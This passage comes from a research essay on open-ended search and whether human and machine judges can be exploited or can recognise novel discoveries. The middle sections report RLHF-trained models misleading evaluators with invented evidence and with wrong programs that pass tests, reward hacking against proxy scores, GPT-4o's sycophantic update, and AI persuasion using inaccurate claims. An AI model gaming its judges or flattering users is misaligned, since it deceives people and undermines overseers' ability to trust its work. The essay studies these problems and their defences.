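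Preference training may hide the less typical answers without erasing them. The researchers give the example of a chatbot that tells the same coffee joke five times when asked five times for a joke. They suggest asking for five jokes at once, with the probability of each. In creative writing, this method made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied and recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. When people rated the variety of pairs of jokes from 1 to 4, the average was 1.83 for separate requests, 2.93 for a plain list and 3.01 for a list with probabilities, so most of the gain for jokes came from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise finds the method no better than asking a model to list all the answers it can. With both methods, users have to know that something is missing before they can ask for it.

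### Do different models give the same answers?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each. They measured how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

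Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to the same question will inevitably share a topic and format. They measured pairs of answers that expressed different ideas and found that 20% to 32% also exceeded a similarity of 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so topic and format don't explain all of the effect. But neither team collected human answers for comparison, and people asked for a metaphor about time might also call it a river.

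Jiang and colleagues had described the models' metaphors as forming two groups, one about rivers and one about weavers. In 750 responses from 15 newer models, Schaeffer and colleagues still found the river in a striking 80.5%, but they also found pickpockets, glaciers, candles and many other rarer comparisons. They conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish the hivemind, but they don't claim to have disproved it.

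If finished models resemble one another, the cause might be shared training text or training on one another's output. Comparing the same model before and after preference training is more informative, but the results vary. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites one study in which learning from example answers preserved variety and training on preferences reduced it. It also cites researchers who traced one model's tendency to write about a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its training data. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), some model families lose most of their variety while learning from examples and others during preference training, and some models produce more varied text than the text they are meant to match. The usual training of chatbots seems to reduce variety, but it is unclear how much of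 the loss comes from people's choices.

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that each answer can score well by itself while the whole set becomes repetitive. A labeller who sees two answers at a time is unlikely to notice that the model has given thousands of other people the same joke. A Picbreeder user, however, would notice at once if all 15 pictures on the screen looked alike.

Reward models also match human ratings less well when people disagree about an answer. Jiang and colleagues found this by having 25 people judge each of many answers and comparing answers of similar overall quality. A search for new directions may most need to keep the answers that people disagree about.

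### Learning from people what counts as different

The designers of a quality-diversity search usually choose which differences define its niches. *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposes learning those differences from people's judgments instead. A person sees three artifacts and judges whether the second or the third is more like the first.

A program describes each artifact with a list of features and compresses the list into two numbers, z. If the person says that artifact 2 is more like artifact 1 than artifact 3 is, training reduces

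max(0, m + D(z₁, z₂) − D(z₁, z₃))

where D is distance and m is a margin. Suppose m is 0.1, artifact 2 is at a distance of 0.9 from artifact 1, and artifact 3 is at 0.6. The loss is 0.4, so training moves artifact 2 closer and artifact 3 further away. The loss reaches zero once artifact 2 is the nearer by at least 0.1. The two numbers then become the axes of a grid, and each cell of the grid is a niche.

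The program updates the axes four times, at the start of the search and after 10%, 25% and 50% of it, using judgments of artifacts from the growing archive. Ding and colleagues compared this with a version closer to standard RLHF, which uses the same number of judgments, all of random artifacts and all made before the search begins. The tests included finding ways for a robot arm to reach as many positions as possible and steering a robot to different parts of a maze. The scores combine quality and variety.

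| | Robot arm: everything found | Robot arm: final archive | Maze: everything found | Maze: final archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axes updated during the search | 72.5 | 56.4 | 42.0 | 22.5 |
| Axes learned beforehand | 54.5 | 31.8 | 35.6 | 23.7 |
| Correct axes supplied by the researchers | 74.8 | 74.8 | 42.7 | 42.7 |

Asking about newer artifacts helped the search find much more in both tasks, which supports letting people see what a search is producing now instead of relying on what they said about its early output. But in the maze, updating the axes made no clear difference to the final archive, which scored about half as well as one with the correct axes. A program, rather than people, answered the questions in both tests by measuring positions, so the researchers knew the correct axes. With 20% of the program's answers reversed, the updated version still beat the one without updates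 on the robot arm, but real people's mistakes may be less random.

Ding and colleagues then used the method to generate images with Stable Diffusion. A model trained on human judgments of about 20,000 image triplets made 10,000 similarity judgments, and another model scored how well each image matched the prompt. For comparison, the researchers generated random images and kept those that best matched the prompt. In a blind test with 50 judgments for each of 100 prompts, people rated the new method's images more varied 66.7% of the time and the comparison images more varied 24.8% of the time. They preferred the new method's images 58.4% of the time and the comparison images 31.9% of the time.

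The method doesn't learn what people find interesting. For pictures of a bear in a national park, one axis ran from large bears to small ones, and the other from rocky landscapes to green ones. People can see those differences without caring about them, and nobody could redirect the search from bear size to something else. People supplied the notion of similarity, while a model scored quality and the program chose the parents.

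*Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a similar method, also for quality-diversity search. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) starts from RLHF instead, training one language model to give good answers in several distinct modes so that a high-scoring kind of answer need not displace the rest. Neither method lets people branch from a result they like. Combining these methods with a site like Picbreeder could allow this. The learned axes would help users find unfamiliar artifacts, and users would choose which ones to build on.

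## Can a search exploit its human and machine judges?

Selection acts only on what a judge can see. If a person picks the pictures that look most like butterflies, or a model picks the answers that sound most helpful, anything that makes an artifact look better will spread, whether or not it makes the artifact better. This can happen without anyone intending it or the artifacts planning it. Muir's hens, for example, looked like better layers because they pecked their rivals.

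The harm from exploiting a judge depends on how much looking good can differ from being good. On Picbreeder the two were nearly the same, because Secretan and colleagues wanted the site to collect images that interest at least one user. Faces and eyes are among its most common tags, which may reflect a human weakness for faces, but a face that pleased somebody still met that standard. The risk is greater when a score stands in for what people want, such as a correct answer, because selection can raise the score without improving the answer. The danger is greatest with a system that can predict its judge's reactions, since it could find weaknesses that random variation would rarely reach.

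### Pictures that fool a classifier

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used as the judge AlexNet, an image classifier trained on 1.3 million photographs to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. As in Innovation Engines, an evolutionary search kept the image that AlexNet labelled most confidently in each category. After 5,000 generations, its median confidence was 88%, about the same as for real photographs, but people who didn't know the labels would not have recognised most of the objects.

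The researchers encoded the images with CPPNs, as Picbreeder does. Picbreeder's users had already bred pictures that both people and AlexNet could recognise, so the encoding did not rule out recognisable images. AlexNet only had to tell a starfish from 999 other categories, and a few features were enough. The "starfish" combined a starfish's orange with the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Repeating a feature many times often raised AlexNet's confidence a little. When the researchers evolved every pixel separately instead, AlexNet was at least 99% confident about images in 45 categories, including some that looked like television static.

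A search can exploit its judge and still produce something that people want to look at. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for recognisable pictures, so by their standard the search failed. But they entered some of the images in a selective competition at the University of Wyoming Art Museum, which accepted and displayed them.

### How a score rises while quality falls

Reward models have a similar weakness. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the quality of answers changes as training pushes up the scores they get from reward models. Asking people at every step would have cost too much, so the researchers treated a large reward model's scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised answers against a small model and scored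 the results with the large one.

They used two methods of optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true score follows

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

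Here α describes the early gains and β how strongly the reward model's errors reduce them. For reinforcement learning with the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.5, the formula gives:

| Distance d | 1 | 2.7 | 5 | 7.4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0 | −1.5 |

Quality peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), or about 2.7. By 7.4 the answers are no better than at the start, and after that they are worse. The small model's score keeps rising, so a developer who watches only that score sees steady progress. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it also predicted the results when they tried 60,000.

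Random error alone would not make quality fall. Suppose a score is the true value plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed, then

expected gain in value = gain in score × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(noise))

This has the same form as the breeder's equation, with the ratio of variances in place of heritability. If value and noise have equal variance, an answer that scores 10 points above average will be only 5 points better on average.

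Gao and colleagues think the decline is mainly due to optimisation producing answers unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were better in the training data, for example, the reward model may keep favouring longer answers well after the extra words stop helping. Open-ended search should be especially prone to this because it seeks unfamiliar artifacts.

Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that have no separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a law that accounts for how much preference data the reward model had. The law explains 97%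 to 99% of the variation in the paper's experiments.

All three teams used a language model to represent human judgment, so they measured how far one model's score drifts from another's. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out any difference between what labellers choose and what people really want. They also say their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

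### When the judges are people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge outputs that a language model produced before and after RLHF. In a reading task, the model chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for it, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, the model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it and write their own tests. Each task used 250 questions, and the evaluators did not know which version of the model had produced each output.

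The researchers trained the reading model twice, first with a reward model based on human judgments of similar arguments and then with a reward model based on general chatbot preferences. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. This imitated the students, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

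| | Reading, specialised reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved outputs more often after training, although hardly more of the outputs were correct. With the specialised reward, evaluators did worse than chance. They earned more for correct decisions and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they weren't being lazy.

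After training, the reading model backed wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and contradicted itself less. Wrong programs became harder to read and often passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, even though those tests were not used in training. Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, but rewarding programs for passing easy tests was apparently enough to produce programs that suited the way evaluators checked them.

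In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the original study's training code. The code cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model received no passage. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, but could still earn a reward for a plausible argument.

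Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward, using full passages instead of cut ones, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The cuts alone may therefore not explain the original result. They did not repeat the human study.

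*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that cutting text is common in training and that they withheld the passage to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. Studying that situation is reasonable, but it makes the reading results a poor guide to what happens when training is done well. The programming result is more robust. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut off, but the critics would be "somewhat surprised" if such faults explained most of the effect.

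### Flattery and flashy prose

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company started withdrawing it three days later. According to Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of its main reward signal.

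Human review failed here when OpenAI gave more weight to users' approval than to its testers' doubts. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers found the model slightly "off", but that OpenAI launched it because users had responded well in A/B tests, which compare reactions to two versions.

People's liking for agreement also affects more formal labelling. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes how Sharma and colleagues analysed preference data from Anthropic and found that evaluators were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. A reward model that predicted those evaluators' preferences perfectly would also reward agreement.

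Fiction may have a similar problem. *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses stories by DeepSeek's R1 and an experimental OpenAI model. The stories are full of "eyeball kicks", flashy phrases that impress at first glance, such as a jar of laughter shattering. A rater comparing two stories quickly may prefer the one with the jar, but readers tire of such phrases when they appear every few sentences. The essay attributes the style to RLHF with untrained raters, but this is a guess, because it says only that the models were "likely" trained that way and doesn't compare their writing before and after.

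### Systems told to persuade

An AI system that can argue for its own artifacts might influence its judges more directly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with an AI system or a person. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the AI systems raised agreement by about 14 points and elite debaters raised it by 8.3. The debaters had chosen the issues, researched them in advance and could win £1,000.

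The AI systems also got people to give more money. Participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence, while talking to professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity raised it by about 7 pence.

The AI systems' advantage in political arguments seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while human debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against AI. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people hardly noticed the difference, as the share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of 0.05 with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

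Hackenburg and colleagues told the systems to persuade, so they measured how well the systems can do it, not whether persuasion would emerge from a search without that instruction. But an automated researcher may well submit a written argument for each result, and a judge who reads it would face the same large number of claims.

The effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. This fading offers little protection in an open-ended search, because a judge who picks a parent while impressed has already influenced the next generation. By the time the judge reconsiders, the search may have built a great deal on that choice.

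### When exposure changes taste

A search can also change its judges slowly, without persuading them of anything. People choose from what it shows them, their choices determine what it shows next, and what they see may change what they like. They may grow fond of a style as it becomes familiar, or tire of it and want something more extreme.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose artifacts start at 0 on some scale and the judges initially prefer 10. In each round, selection moves the artifacts 20% of the way towards the judges' current taste, and exposure to the artifacts changes that taste.

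| What exposure does to taste in each round | Where artifacts and taste meet |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 |
| Moves it towards the artifacts by 5% of the gap | 8 |
| Moves it away from the artifacts by 5% of the gap | 13.3 |
| Moves it away from the artifacts by 20% of the gap | Never |

The judges end up equally satisfied at 8, 10 and 13.3, so we can't tell from their approval whether the search found what they originally wanted. Dog breeders who get used to flat faces and then want the next litter to have even flatter ones are an example of the 13.3 case. If taste moves away as fast as selection follows it, the artifacts keep getting more extreme indefinitely.

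A change in taste can also be an improvement, as when someone learns to enjoy a new kind of music. To detect changes in taste, a team could collect judgments before a run starts and later compare its regular judges with people who have seen none of the artifacts. If the two groups disagreed, the team would still have to decide whose taste to follow.

### How well do the defences work?

None of these experiments had people judge a long open-ended search where researchers could also measure value independently of their judgments. Picbreeder ran for years but had no such measure. Wen and colleagues could check correctness, but they studied fixed tasks with one model before and after training. The evidence for the defences below therefore comes from simpler settings.

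A team can keep some judges out of the selection process and use them only to check the results. This works better if those judges have different weaknesses from the judge that guides the search. When Nguyen and colleagues showed their fooling images to a second network of the same design, it gave the same label 64% of the time. Networks of different designs gave the same label 17% to 21% of the time. Wen and colleagues' evaluators also took no part in the training, but they were still misled by a model whose training reward imitated human judgment. A separate judge also loses its independence if the team keeps adjusting the search until that judge approves.

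Putting several judges inside the search gives weaker protection against exploitation. When Nguyen and colleagues averaged the confidence of three networks, evolution still found images with at least 90% confidence in 231 of the 1,000 categories.

The team could also retrain the judge on artifacts that have fooled it. Fifteen rounds of this made no difference for a network that reads handwritten digits, but for one trained on photographs, a single round cut the median confidence in new fooling images from 88% to 12%. However, the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder images in the "fooling" category. It had partly learned to reject anything made with a CPPN, so a search that used it as a judge could lose good pictures along with bad ones.

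Collecting fresh human judgments during training should help a reward model in a similar way. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same total distance into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds β · d · ln k to the true score. In the earlier example, four rounds would raise the score at d = 5 from 1.0 to 4.4. They did not test this, and they assumed that α and β stay the same from round to round.

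Good evidence supports using independent tests where there is a right answer. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for answers that were actually correct, it became more accurate, and its remaining errors misled people far less often. No such test exists for whether a picture or a theory is interesting. A team can still check particular claims, such as whether a proof is valid or a chair holds a person's weight, and leave people to judge whether the result is worth pursuing.

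Delaying judgment lets people see what an artifact leads to before they rate it. *RLHS* (2025) simulates the consequences of an answer before asking for a rating, and reports that this produces more useful models than immediate feedback does. The method depends on an accurate simulation, which is hard to ensure for a discovery unlike anything before it. Waiting for real consequences avoids that problem, but a stepping stone may take many generations to lead to something valuable, so the archive has to keep it until then.

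Rotating panels would limit how far exposure changes any one judge's taste. None of the experiments here tested rotation, and it probably wouldn't help with weaknesses that most people share. In Wen and colleagues' three set-ups, error rates rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of the evaluators, so replacing them with similar people would have helped little. New judges also don't know what the search has already produced, and may be impressed by a trick that earlier judges had learned to ignore.

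The simplest defence is to optimise less. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect on true quality as stopping early. But a team can't tell from the reward model's score when true quality has peaked, because that score keeps rising. The team needs regular judgments from a source it trusts more, and an open-ended search would need them for as long as it runs.

A team can also restrict a system's messages to its judges. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited length and speed, the AI system lost its advantage over the debaters but was still about as persuasive as they were. Judges could instead examine an artifact before reading any argument for it, though they might then miss merits that only an explanation would reveal.

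## Can people recognise the value of a discovery that is new to them?

People can misjudge a discovery even when nothing is exploiting their weaknesses. One reader of a new theorem may be unable to follow the proof, and another may follow it but wrongly dismiss the result as unimportant. A reader who avoids both problems may still be unable to say what the theorem is worth, because its value depends on what other mathematicians later prove with it.

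People can miss the value of a new discovery for different reasons, which need different remedies. Teaching helps people who don't understand the discovery, but it may do little for people who understand it and underrate it because it is unfamiliar. If the value depends on later work, even a perfect judge has to wait for that work.

### How reviewers score unfamiliar proposals

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in a real grant competition at an American medical school. Researchers submitted 150 short proposals on endocrine disease, and 142 faculty members each scored 15 of them from 1 to 10 for likely impact. The organisers assigned the proposals at random and hid everyone's names.

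To measure novelty, a librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical keywords, and the researchers calculated what share of the keyword pairs had never appeared together in a database of 21 million articles. They estimate that the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel one, other things being equal, which is a large drop given that scores averaged 5.7. The drop came mostly from the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the least novel proposals, a little more novelty raised scores, so reviewers did not object to new ideas in general.

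The size of the penalty depends heavily on statistical adjustments. Boudreau and colleagues adjusted for the proposal's topic and length and the applicant's record, using the 689 scores for which they had this information. Without these adjustments, the drop was only 0.25 points, too small to distinguish from zero. They argue that the adjusted figure is closer to the truth, because adding adjustments generally made the estimated penalty larger. But they could not observe how good the proposals really were, and they accept that very novel projects may be worse on average. *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), an earlier version of the study, reports that doubts about feasibility could account for less than half of the penalty.

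Specialists are the people most likely to understand a new idea, but reviewers whose own research was closest to a proposal also scored it about a point lower than the most distant reviewers did. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists notice more flaws. If the closest specialist, rather than the whole group, had ranked the proposals, the average proposal would have moved by about 32 places out of 150.

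### Papers that found their readers late

A paper's later citations give a rough check on early opinions of it. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against novelty in science*, call a paper novel if it combines earlier knowledge in a way that no previous paper had. They tracked citations to 1,056,936 articles published in 2001. According to VoxEU's summary of the study, also titled *Bias against novelty in science*, novel papers were less likely to be among the most cited when the count covered less than five years, and significantly more likely only when it covered at least nine.

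Bruegel's *Bias against novelty in science* reports that the additional citations to novel papers came from outside their own fields. Researchers in a paper's own field may have underrated it, or they may have judged correctly that it was of little use to them. Novel papers also varied more in how many citations they received, so a funder who backed all of them would have paid for many failures.

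Some papers wait much longer. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, measured delayed recognition in 22 million papers. They draw a straight line from a paper's citations in the year it appeared to its citations in its best year. If ℓ_t is the height of the line in year t and c_t is the number of citations the paper actually received that year, its score is

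B = Σ (ℓ_t − c_t) / max(1, c_t)

added up from publication to the best year. A paper that nobody cites until year 10, when it gets 20 citations, scores 90. If its citations had risen steadily by two a year to the same peak, it would have scored 0.

Ke and colleagues found every degree of delay in recognition, with no clear boundary between ordinary papers and the extreme cases, which researchers call sleeping beauties. Many sleeping beauties became influential more than 50 years after publication. For a 1901 paper by the statistician Karl Pearson, the delay was over a century. The paper set out the basis of principal component analysis, which summarises many measurements with a few numbers and became far more useful once computers could do the arithmetic. Early readers may have understood the idea and judged its usefulness correctly for their time. Work by famous scientists can be delayed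 too. The paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on a paradox in quantum mechanics is one of the top sleeping beauties in physics.

Most papers that are neglected at first stay neglected. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) estimates that a paper with few or no citations in its first five years has about a one in a thousand chance of becoming a sleeping beauty. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) reports that, for papers that almost nobody cites, the chance falls steeply as the years pass. These studies can't count valuable papers that nobody ever noticed.

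### Move 37 and the professionals

Games offer a better test of judgment because a good move helps a player win. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol at Go. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, write that AlphaGo's move 37 in one game completely surprised Lee and the commentators. People still discuss it as an example of knowledge that only a machine had.

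People can be surprised by a move without misjudging it, and winning a game doesn't prove that any one move was good, so how professionals played afterwards is stronger evidence. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021. It used KataGo, another superhuman program, to compare the chance of winning after each move with the chance after the best alternative. The quality of play changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of similar programs in 2017.

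Players also began to depart from known games sooner. In each game, Shin and colleagues identified the first move that produced a sequence nobody had played before. The figures below are their estimates of average move quality, adjusted for the player and the stage of the game, with ordinary moves before AlphaGo set to zero.

| | Before superhuman AI | After superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moves that first departed from known games | −0.61 | +0.50 |
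| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Before 2016, new moves were clearly worse than others on average, so professionals had good reason to distrust them. Afterwards, new moves were nearly as good as others. Grant reviewers might also be right to distrust novelty if most novel proposals are poor, so a penalty for novelty doesn't by itself prove bias.

The players seem to have learned more than a list of moves. About 60% of their moves differed from KataGo's first choice, and the quality of those moves improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99% of games had left all known sequences by move 21 and players could hardly have memorised what to do next. Players also replied better when an opponent had just departed from the program's preferred line. The timing of these improvements is hard to explain without AI, although the study has no comparison group of professionals without access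 to it and measures move quality with a program of the same general kind as the ones players studied.

Go players had advantages that most judges of discoveries lack. They could try a strange move, see who won and use a program to evaluate the alternatives, all in one afternoon.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Schut and colleagues tried to teach people directly. They studied how the self-taught program AlphaZero plays chess. Its neural network represents a position as a long list of numbers, and the researchers treated a concept as a direction, v, in the space of such lists. To find one, they minimised

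‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute sizes of v's components,

subject to constraints taken from AlphaZero's play. This favours directions that use few components and so leave out irrelevant information.

They then filtered the concepts twice. A second AI agent that did not know a concept had to be able to learn it. The concept also had to be more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. To check this, the researchers tried to rebuild v from the main patterns in each set of games and calculated

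novelty = error with human patterns − error with AlphaZero's patterns

The researchers kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the smaller error for every number of patterns they tried. This filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teaching test.

Four of the world's top grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts each. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles and solved new ones based on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Their percentages correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

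| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The players' combined score rose from 25% to 46%. This is encouraging, but each round had only 52 puzzles, and no players took both tests without the lesson in between. The second set may have been easier, and practice alone may have helped. The filter also removed concepts that another AI agent could not learn, so the result is weak evidence about whether people could learn AlphaZero's most difficult ideas.

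The grandmasters' comments help separate misunderstanding from underrating, because some players could see AlphaZero's idea but did not trust it enough to play it. In the final round, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose another. Schut and colleagues suspect that the players fell back on strategies they knew better. One grandmaster called a plan to advance a pawn in front of the king "not natural" even after seeing the analysis. Another found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about giving up a pawn for space, but after the lesson rejected its move in a new puzzle on the same concept.

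### When experts overrate an idea

Reviewers can also be too generous to something that looks new. In earlier blind comparisons, experts had judged research ideas written by a language model to be more novel than ideas by human experts. Si and colleagues then tested how such ideas fared in practice, in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025). They randomly assigned ideas from both sources to 43 researchers, who carried them out, and had reviewers score the results. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the changes in average score:

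| | Machine-written ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Expected or actual effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before anyone tried the ideas, reviewers rated the machine-written ones 6.00 for effectiveness and the human ones 4.83. Afterwards the scores were 4.13 and 4.78, a difference that was not statistically significant.

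The way the system chose its ideas may be part of the explanation. It generated 4,000 candidates per topic and used a ranking program to pick the best. If the ranking was inaccurate, the winners were bound to lose some of their appeal in practice. The drop in novelty is odder, because carrying out an idea doesn't make it less new. The first reviewers may have been responding partly to how original the proposal sounded.

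These results don't contradict the grant study. Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty by counting keyword pairs and asked reviewers about impact, while Si and colleagues asked reviewers how novel the ideas seemed. An idea can seem new without departing far from the literature. Reviewers might welcome such ideas but distrust a proposal that joins two unconnected fields.

Testing an idea resolves only some of the uncertainty about its value. It shows whether a method works in its first experiment, but a method that fails there may still be a stepping stone to one that works.

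### Must an open-ended system teach its observers?

Hughes and colleagues define a system as open-ended only if people can learn from what it makes. They conclude that once people can no longer follow a system, it stops being open-ended for them. They argue that any open-ended system worth building must "bring human observers along with it". Other AI systems could explain its behaviour, or it could be designed to teach from the start. They add that it should point out unexpected and possibly important artifacts, since users can't ask about things they don't know exist.

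A discovery can be valuable even if people can't follow it. A patient can benefit from a drug that no chemist understands, and a trial can show that it works. Understanding matters more when people have to decide what to explore next. A trial of one drug doesn't show whether its chemistry would be a good starting point for others.

One way to keep people involved is to slow the search down. Suppose a search makes one important discovery a day and a specialist needs a week to understand each. After a year, the specialist has understood 52 and has 313 waiting. Limiting the search to one discovery a week would prevent the backlog, but the search would make only a seventh as many discoveries. Seven specialists could keep up with the faster search, but each would understand only a seventh of the discoveries and might miss how they connect to the rest.

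Go suggests that slowing down a search isn't always necessary. Professionals improved by studying programs that were already far better than they were, even though nobody slowed the programs' development to let them catch up. However, the rules of Go stayed the same, so what players learned in 2017 was still useful in 2021. A search that moves into new subjects would give people less time to benefit from what they had learned. Slowing down also doesn't help people judge discoveries whose value depends on later work, because it delays that work too.

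Teaching as the search proceeds seems better where possible, but it can distort selection. If a search keeps only ideas that can be taught, as the filter in the chess study did, it discards ideas that people might have understood with a better teacher or ten more years of mathematics. A safer approach would be to use teachability to decide what to show people now, and to store the rest.

A team also needs to check that the teaching worked, because people who have heard a persuasive explanation may think they understand an artifact when they don't. Schut and colleagues tested the grandmasters on new positions, which are harder to solve without understanding the idea. A mathematician could try using a machine's new method on an unsolved problem before judging its worth, though this would take far longer than solving a chess puzzle.

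### Does keeping everything remove the need for foresight?

Perhaps nobody has to recognise a discovery early if the search keeps everything and people judge it later. Readers could rediscover Pearson's paper because libraries still had it, and Picbreeder's users could breed a skull because the site had kept its unpromising ancestors. POET, a system Hughes and colleagues discuss, reuses old work without predicting its value. It trains many agents, each in its own environment, and periodically moves agents into other environments and measures how well they do. Some eventually solve environments that agents could not learn to solve through direct training.

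That works because POET can score an agent automatically. For most discoveries, somebody has to look at the old artifact again or build on it, and storing it makes neither of these likely. Suppose a search makes a million artifacts a day, keeps them all and picks 100,000 parents a day at random from the archive. On day D the archive holds D million artifacts, so each has a 0.1/D chance of being picked. The expected number of times that the search picks an artifact from day 100 by day 1,000 is about

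0.1 × ln(1,000/100) = 0.23.

By day 10,000, more than 27 years into the run, it is still only 0.46. Most artifacts will never have offspring, although the search has discarded nothing.

Searching the archive for neglected work is as slow as auditing what a model has rejected, and people may not recognise a valuable artifact when they find it. A language model could read much faster, but *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that reviews written by language models focus too much on technical validity and less on novelty than expert reviews do. Showing old artifacts to people from other fields may work better, because the extra citations that novel papers received came from other fields.

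The archive also contains only what somebody chose to make. Boudreau and colleagues cite an estimate that scientists abandon between a third and a half of the projects for which they fail to get a grant. Even if the proposals are kept, the results that would have shown their value don't exist. The same is true of any idea that takes more effort to develop than to write down. Keeping everything makes a rejection easier to reverse, but people still have to decide which ideas to develop, before anyone can know what they are worth.

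## Who chooses the direction in automated research?

AI systems can now take an idea to a finished paper or program, so choosing which ideas to develop has become a practical matter. Research involves setting a question, proposing ideas, choosing which to pursue and checking the results. Engineers can give some of these jobs to a machine and leave the rest to people, so knowing that a system is "automated" isn't enough to know who directs it.

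### Three systems that do research

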